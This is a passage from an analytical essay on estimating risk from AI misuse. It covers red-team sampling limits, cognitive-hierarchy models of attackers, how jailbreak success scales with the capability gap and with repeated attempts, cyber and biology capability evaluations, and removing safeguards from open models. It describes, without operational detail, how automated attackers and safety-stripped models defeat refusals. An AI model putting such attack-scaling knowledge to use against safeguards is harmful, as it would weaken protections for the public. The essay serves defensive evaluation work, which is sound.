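All of these limits assume that every attacker is equally likely to enter the sample, but the most skilled have reasons to stay out. Someone who plans to use or sell a jailbreak gains little by entering a public competition, and a state agency would reveal its methods by taking part. Developers' records of detected misuse also undercount the most skilled attackers.

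*Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have had no burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but the conclusion is much weaker if only 10% reply, even if none of them reports one. With attackers, absence from the sample is also related to sophistication, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose that attackers above *K* are a tenth as likely as others to appear in the sample. After 300 attackers with none above *K*, the 95% upper limit on their share of all attackers is then about 9% instead of 1%. If attackers above *K* never appear in samples, the result puts no limit on their share.

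Statisticians have better methods for estimating the chance of meeting a type they have not yet seen, but these methods have the same weakness. In its simplest form, the Good–Turing estimator divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 6 of 300 attackers each used a method that nobody else used, the chance that the next attacker uses a new one is about 6/300, or 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop testing. A developer can check the upper limit on this chance after every session and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee.

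Their method resembles a series of bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some threshold *u*. The bettor starts with a capital of 1. After each session, the capital is multiplied by

1 + *λ*(*u* − *x*)

where *x* is 1 if the session revealed a new type of failure and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. With *u* = 10% and *λ* = 0.5, a session without a new type multiplies the capital by 1.05, and one with a new type multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance of a new type is still 10% or more, the bettor loses money or breaks even on average, and has at most a 5% chance of ever turning 1 into 20. A capital of 20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. In this simplified version, 62 sessions in a row without a new type would be enough. Li and colleagues average over many sizes of bet and many starting points, so that the numerous discoveries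 at the start of testing do not ruin the bettor.

One test of the method used records of people using AI coding agents, sorted into 538 types of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%, because new types kept turning up. The records came from ordinary use, with nobody trying to defeat the test.

Li and colleagues also allow the test sessions to differ from real use, provided that the developer knows how they differ. If a kind of task makes up 1% of real use but only 0.1% of the test, each new failure on it counts ten times. The developer must know the ratio between the two shares, and it must never exceed some fixed number. When real use includes a kind of attacker who is absent from the test, calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero, and the guarantee fails however many sessions the developer runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*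 (2026), which calculates limits on how often AI agents complete dangerous tasks, similarly warns that its certificates depend on assumptions about how results carry over to other conditions, and that an audit does not test those assumptions.

### When higher levels behave alike

Sampling cannot show what attackers outside the sample would do, but a theory might predict it. One argument from the cognitive hierarchy model is that a red team can stop at a moderate level because all higher levels behave in nearly the same way.

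A level-7 player believes the others are at levels 0 to 6. At *τ* = 1.5, this player puts only about 0.35% of the weight on level 6 and spreads the rest over levels 0 to 5 in the same proportions as a level-6 player does. The two players therefore expect almost the same opponents. Camerer and colleagues point out that as *k* grows, players at levels *k* and *k*+1 come to have the same beliefs, make the same choices and expect the same payoffs, so thinking one step further no longer helps.

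The model also shows how large an action's advantage must be for all higher levels to choose it too. At *τ* = 1.5, any player above level 6 puts at most 0.45% of the weight on opponents at level 6 or higher. These opponents can change the difference in expected payoff between two actions by at most 0.45% of the range between the best and worst possible payoffs. If a level-6 attacker's preferred action beats the alternatives by more than about that margin, every higher level will choose it too, and a red team that had reproduced level 6 would in effect have tested every level above it.

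The guarantee is much weaker when testing stops at a lower level or *τ* is higher. If a red team stops at level 3, the favourite action must lead by about 24% of the range. If *τ* is 3.7, as Camerer and colleagues estimated for game theorists, even stopping at level 6 requires a lead of about 20%. An evaluator who expects sophisticated attackers therefore has to test higher levels before this argument applies.

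A stronger result holds for every value of *τ*. Once players at some level choose a pure equilibrium strategy (one without randomising), every higher level chooses it too. Suppose level *k* is the first to do so. The strategy is a best response to levels 0 to *k*−1, because level *k* chose it. It is also a best response to level *k*, because equilibrium strategies are best responses to each other. So it is a best response to any mixture of the two, which is what level *k*+1 expects to face. The same reasoning applies at each further level. In a game between attackers and defenders, the result applies only once both sides have reached their part of the equilibrium.

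If the attackers at level *K* and the developer's defence were already in a pure equilibrium, an attacker would gain nothing from more reasoning, and an evaluator would have a strong reason not to test higher levels. But Camerer and colleagues caution that high levels do not reach an equilibrium in every game, and real attackers can depart from the model's assumptions in at least three ways.

### New moves, near-ties and changing defences

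The cognitive hierarchy model cannot predict the payoff of a new action, even when the levels agree about the known ones. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models attackers who combine skills. The defender's effort is limited, so as the number of possible combinations grows, its coverage of each one falls and attackers do better. Ten skills make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. An attacker who knows more techniques but reasons no further ahead could therefore defeat a defence that had held against every attacker the red team imitated.

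When an attacker values two plans almost equally, a tiny change in its beliefs can reverse its choice. Suppose that a level-6 attacker values plan A at 100 and plan B at 99.9, and that plan B would be worth 150 against a level-6 defender. A level-7 attacker gives such defenders 0.35% of the weight, so the value of plan B rises to about 100.08 and the attacker switches. The attacker gains almost nothing by switching, but the harm to others could increase much more. If plan A does 1 unit of harm and plan B does 50, testing at level 6 underestimates the level-7 attacker's harm by a factor of 50. To rule this out, a red team would have to examine the plans its attackers nearly chose as well as the ones they carried out.

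Defences that respond to attackers can also restart the sequence. The earlier game with three routes, worth 3, 2 and 1 units to an attacker, has no pure equilibrium, because an attacker can always avoid a fixed guard. At *τ* = 1.5, every attacker at level 2 or above still chooses route 2, so a red team that reproduced level 2 would correctly predict the higher levels. At *τ* = 3.7, levels 2 and 3 choose route 2, but developers who reason three steps ahead expect this and guard it. Attackers at level 4 and above anticipate those developers and return to route 1. A developer who saw only levels 0 to 3 might decide to guard route 2 permanently. Attackers at level 4 or above, about half the population, would then do 3 units of harm each.

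Real developers change their safeguards after every serious report, and attackers acquire better tools. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an automated attacker tested and revised its attacks against a model from the GPT-5 series. Its success rate rose as it sent more queries to the target, even though the attacker's model stayed the same. The highest level a red team can reproduce one month may therefore be ordinary a few months later for anyone who can pay for more computing.

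### Attack success and the capability gap

If attackers of increasing skill converged, their success rates should level off. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, with 29 models as targets. The attackers were open-weight models with their safety training removed so that they would not refuse to take part. Each used up to four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers kept the best result for each pair.

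They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score (rank correlation above 0.84). This does not look like convergence, although a test score differs from a number of reasoning steps. More capable targets were also harder to break.

For any one target, success depended on the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues first convert each score *a* to its logit, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The gap *δ* is the attacker's logit minus the target's. The success rate then follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

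success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*kδ* + *b*)))

The median curve has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. An attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. The rate is 72% if the attacker is one unit stronger and 94% if it is two units stronger. If the target scores 50%, an attacker one unit stronger scores 73%. A red team only as capable as the target would therefore measure less than half the success rate of an attacker one unit stronger.

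The researchers also used the curve to forecast how well human red teams will do against future models. They assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the test. The curve then gives these success rates.

| Target's score | Forecast success of a human red-teamer |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that red-teaming by people will become less effective as models overtake them. If so, a human team's failure to break a future model will become weaker evidence of what a stronger AI attacker could do. But their study had no human attackers, and it is doubtful that one exam score can represent them. Social science scores predicted attack success better than science and engineering scores did, which suggests that persuasion matters. The researchers also note that people carry discoveries from one request to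 the next, while the automated attackers started afresh each time. The UK institute's experts, who had privileged access, could still break GPT-5.6 Sol within hours.

The evidence about an attacker stronger than any the researchers tested is weaker than 600 pairs might suggest. Their best attackers scored about 62%, and an attacker at 89.8% is about 1.7 units stronger. The forecast assumes that only the gap between attacker and target matters, so this attacker would do as well against a strong target as a weaker attacker does against a target that is weaker by the same amount. The researchers checked one curve, fitted to the Qwen2.5 family, on newer commercial models, and it predicted the results well, but those models were new targets facing attackers already in the study. A more direct test would be to fit the curve to the weaker attackers alone and see whether it predicts the success of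 the strongest.

Among the targets, four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, possibly because of unusually heavy safety training, and the forecast excludes them. Better attack methods also shifted the curve in the attackers' favour, and a model trained specifically to attack others could shift it too without scoring any higher on the exam. The curve is therefore a useful forecast for attackers who resemble those in the study but use a better model, but it does not set an upper limit for attackers with better methods.

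### Forecasts for more queries from the same attackers

Researchers have had more success predicting what happens when similar attackers try more often. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a specified harmful answer. These estimates show how close the model came to failing, since it can pass a single test on a request that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing that answer.

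The highest probability to expect among *n* requests, *p*, tends to grow regularly with *n*. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −ln *p* shrinks by roughly the same factor. If *p* is 0.1% for 100 requests and 1% for 1,000, then −ln *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. Two more reductions of a third give a *p* of 4.6% for 10,000 requests and 13% for 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test.

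When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. They tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude.

But all the requests came from the same source. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in the test and in later use come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They leave changes in the kind of request to further work. Their forecast therefore covers a thousand times as many attempts by attackers like those in the test, but no attempts by someone with a better method.

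Several studies in 2026 extended this work. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer by sampling from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. The results also show that checking a single answer per request can understate the risk. One version of Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely response, but to 74% of them at least once when they tried each request 10,000 times.

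Angell and colleagues could predict the worst case among new requests when these were rewordings from the same collection as those tested. But one ordinary paraphrase of a single request raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. An attacker who happens to choose better words can therefore exceed a forecast based on someone else's wording without being more sophisticated.

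Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how the success rate grows with the number of attempts per request. If a share *F* of requests has withstood *n* attempts, they estimate that the share that will withstand *N* attempts is

*F* × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

where *α* measures how quickly the remaining requests give way. If 40% withstand 100 attempts and *α* is 0.4, about 16% will withstand 1,000. On average, their forecasts for 1,000 attempts, made from 100, were wrong by less than two percentage points. Each *α* belongs to one combination of attacker, target, grader and set of requests, and they warn that it may change if the requests do. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that *α* stays constant even then, and proposes a model in which it drifts as attempts accumulate. Biroli's model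 does not describe attackers who learn from one attempt to the next.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what happens when a test lacks a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method of Jones and colleagues to real users' toxic prompts to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

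In another experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and a much stronger kind of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no such attack, in which case the forecast extrapolates from weak attacks to a population that includes strong ones. With 891 prompts, the chance of including at least one is about 94%. When the researchers drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the prompts for later use from the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

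Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a better forecasting formula may not help, because a model's responses to common inputs may carry little information about its responses to rare ones. They propose training the model instead, until its worst failures follow the trend in its milder ones. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60, and also made the worst failures less severe. A developer could use such training to make the worst failures more predictable, but would need examples of the rare inputs to train on, and would have none for an attacker whom nobody has imitated.

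### What each assumption is worth

An evaluator making a claim about attackers above *K* has to choose among these assumptions. The table gives the bound or forecast each assumption supports and a way to test it.

| Assumption | What it gives | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker can do more than *H* | Harm from the tail is at most *N* × *T* × *H* | Measure the model's abilities with safeguards off |
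| Attackers do not share methods | The cap applies to each attacker separately | Track how fast published jailbreaks spread |
| Stronger attackers can do all that weaker ones can | Harm at level *K* is a floor for everyone above | Have expert testers repeat the simplest attacks |
| Every attacker is equally likely to enter the sample | After *n* attackers with none above *K*, the tail is at most about 3/*n* | Hide skilled testers among users and count how many the sample catches |
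| The mix in real use differs from the test by a known, limited ratio | A limit on the chance of a new type of failure | Compare the test with later use, and look for types the test lacked |
| Levels follow a Poisson distribution with *τ* = 1.5 | Fewer than one attacker in 10,000 is above level 8 | Estimate the share at each high level separately |
| Actions and defences are fixed, and level 6 has a clear favourite (at *τ* = 1.5) | All higher levels choose the same action | Bring in a stronger tester and see whether the choice changes |
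| Success depends only on the capability gap | A forecast of a stronger attacker's success rate | Fit the curve to weaker attackers and predict the strongest |
| Later requests resemble those in the test | A forecast for up to 1,000 times as many requests | Fit the trend to one kind of attack and predict another |

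## Do capability results hold for more skilled users, and for later ones?

The cap *H* on the harm an attacker can do comes from a capability evaluation with the safeguards off. This evaluation has its own covered level, which is the evaluators' skill at elicitation. If a user can get more out of the same model with better prompts, better tools, more computing or further training, the true cap is higher than the measured one. A correct result can also become wrong later, as users and their tools improve.

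### How hard the evaluators tried

The Frontier Model Forum's report on capability assessments advises evaluators to match their effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. Evaluators imitate a sophisticated attacker by assuming the attacker can remove the model's safety restrictions, and a less sophisticated one by using common jailbreaks and tools that anyone can get. Some developers keep a "low-refusal" version of a model for testing and may train it further in the dangerous subject.

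Evaluators also have to work out why a model failed. Poor prompting and faulty tools are easy to fix, and an evaluator who mistakes them for a limit of the model will underestimate what it can do. Testing models one at a time can also lead to underestimates, because an attacker might get ideas from one model and practical details from another, even if neither could do the whole task alone.

The Forum's advice leaves open which attacker an evaluator should imitate. An evaluator who imitates a novice's elicitation measures the cap only for novices. But in the bound *N* × *T* × *H*, *H* has to hold for the attackers in the tail, so measuring it requires the best elicitation any of them could manage.

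### Cyber tasks under a fixed budget

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how much a result can depend on the budget. The institute measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The model's budget is 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Each task involves finding and exploiting weaknesses in a self-contained test system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

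In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Over a year, the faster rate multiplies the time horizon by about 5.9 and the slower one by 2.8. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether a new, faster trend has begun. Results on software engineering tasks from the research organisation METR imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

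AISI keeps the token limit low to compare models from different dates. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple agent software understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it.

On its simulated company networks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and believes that performance would probably improve further with more. Recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so the difference between what an evaluator with a small budget and a well-funded attacker can get from a model may be growing. The time horizons are therefore good evidence of how fast models improve but a poor basis for *H*.

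Developers also keep working on a model after evaluators have tested it. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which solved "Cooling Tower", a network no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one version covers a later one with the same name.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, and gives these results, which AISI published on December 1.

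| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A small budget could easily have hidden this ability. If AISI had stopped every run at $100, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have counted as failures. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. A model that makes its own tools needs less help from its user, so a less skilled user could get closer to the experts' result.

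AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes several limits on its finding. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The models also ran without their cyber safeguards, so the result applies to someone with a few hundred dollars and unrestricted use of the model, such as a person who has stolen it or an attacker whose jailbreak leaves its abilities intact.

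Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the targets were different and evaluators have no common standard for "hardened". Irregular's scores also suggest that the lack of active defenders mattered, because a network without them doesn't test evasion (avoiding detection), where Irregular found almost no progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% in evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In vulnerability research and exploitation, it succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

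### What novices gained in biology

A model can carry out a cyber attack by itself, but in biology somebody has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps novices with such work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that mimic how a laboratory makes a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

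Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Because so few succeeded, the 95% interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. If the rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be from about 2% to 17%.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If AI had this effect on the three core tasks, a trial would need well over a thousand people in each group to detect it reliably.

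The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% of the people with AI succeeded, about six days sooner than the others, of whom 55% succeeded. On a task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often gave wrong answers, and the participants struggled to get accurate ones. A more skilled user might have noticed the errors and worked around them. But the trial offers little evidence that practice with AI helps. People who had used AI more before the trial did not clearly benefit more from it in growing cells, and neither did people with more experience of biology, although nearly everyone in the trial was a novice.

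The trial is evidence about a lone novice who has eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and unrestricted models from mid-2025. Apart from the laboratory, this novice resembles the one Clymer and colleagues describe.

Novices also differ from one another. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on two groups of biology novices who did computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did coding tasks and tasks for AI agents. The programmers resemble an attacker with technical training, and the other ten resemble one without it.

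Both studies recruited only novices, so neither measures how much a trained biologist gains from AI. An expert might gain less, because they already know much of what the model could tell them, or more, because they ask better questions and recognise bad answers. The ratio alone would not show which gain matters more. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 6.6% to 9.4%, and an expert's from 60% to 72%. The expert's chance rises by a factor of 1.2 and the novice's by 1.4, but AI adds about four times as many successes per expert as per novice.

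### How the mix of attackers changes after release

Even a perfect test describes only the attackers at the time it is run. If AI helps ordinary users think further ahead, *τ* rises. An increase from 1.5 to 2.5 would raise the share of attackers above level 3 from about 7% to 24%.

An unskilled user can also use a tool built by a more sophisticated attacker without thinking any further ahead than before. Suppose such a tool lets half of the level-0 attackers do what a level-4 attacker can. At *τ* = 1.5, the share of attackers who can act at level 4 or above rises from 6.6% to 17.7%. The average level rises to about 1.95, but a Poisson distribution with that average would put only 13.3% of attackers at level 4 or above. An evaluator who updated *τ* but kept the Poisson distribution would therefore still underestimate the share at those levels.

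Recent attacks show this kind of borrowing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. Attackers are using software designed for red teams with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools.

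However, the NCSC says attackers are exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and their tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. This suggests that ordinary attackers are making more attempts and succeeding more often, but not yet doing what only experts could do before. Some attackers have probably advanced further, since Anthropic has found individuals running campaigns that until recently would have required many skilled people. The NCSC says defenders can easily detect the current tools but warns that later ones may be harder to detect.

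### How far open models are behind

A closed model's safeguards give defenders time to prepare, called the adaptation buffer. This buffer ends once attackers can do the same harm with an open model, so its length depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models took to match the best closed models' earlier scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison using only cyber tests.

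| Open-weight model | Type of test | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber attacks, so an evaluator who assumed the general lag of about three months would underestimate how long closed models stay ahead. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber lag means that closed models can complete tasks about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so if the cyber lag stays the same, an open model could match its cyber abilities in May or June 2027. AISI's result with the safeguards off would then be a reasonable guide to what anyone with enough computing power could do.

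Open models are already useful to attackers. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before their users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test in which GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. All but the poorest attackers in Zhang's grading could afford this. An attacker who runs the model on their own computers also has no account that a developer could close.

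Refusals offer little protection once attackers have the weights. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports tests in which researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They measured dangerous ability in biology by multiplying the share of questions a model answers correctly by the share of harmful requests it agrees to answer. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time but agrees to only 10% of the requests scores 7%. If it agrees to 90% without its safeguards, it scores 63%. Removing the safeguards raised the score more for larger models. A test that leaves refusals in place would therefore underestimate dangerous ability most for the largest open models.

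### Margins, repeated tests and limits on access

Abilities that nobody can elicit at launch may become accessible months later, so the Forum recommends that developers either leave a safety margin or set an expiry date for the result. AISI's doubling times are not enough to set the size of that margin, because they measure how new models improve when elicitation stays roughly the same. The developer needs to know how much better users will get at eliciting abilities from a model already on sale. Evaluators could measure this by testing old models again with the latest tools.

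During preliminary testing of Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyber attacks, although it had not shown that the model reached it. It later rated the model Critical, and AISI considers its own Zero Energy results consistent with that rating. The failures against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests leave some doubt, because OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against hardened systems. But a developer that waits for all the test results to agree may release a dangerous model in the meantime.

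Repeated testing helps most while the developer still controls the model. If a new test shows that users can get more out of a closed model, the developer can strengthen the safeguards, whereas for an open model the result can only warn defenders. Even closed models have to be tested often, because Anthropic's comprehensive assessments are six months apart and an open competitor could reach the same cyber ability in about that time.

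Developers can also restrict who benefits from a model's abilities. OpenAI vets people for its most sensitive services, refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and monitors more of those accounts' activity. These restrictions could keep a better model from turning every casual user into a capable attacker. They are less effective against experts who make dangerous work look routine, and they don't apply to open models.

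Defenders use the same models. In a two-week project, the AI Security Institute used several of them to look for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Horne still expected a sharp rise in attacks.

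Attackers may benefit from AI sooner than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) cites a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix reaches users, and Lee's test shows that a published fix can help attackers in the meantime. Much of the benefit to defenders therefore depends on how quickly organisations install updates. The NCSC says that established security practices would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.
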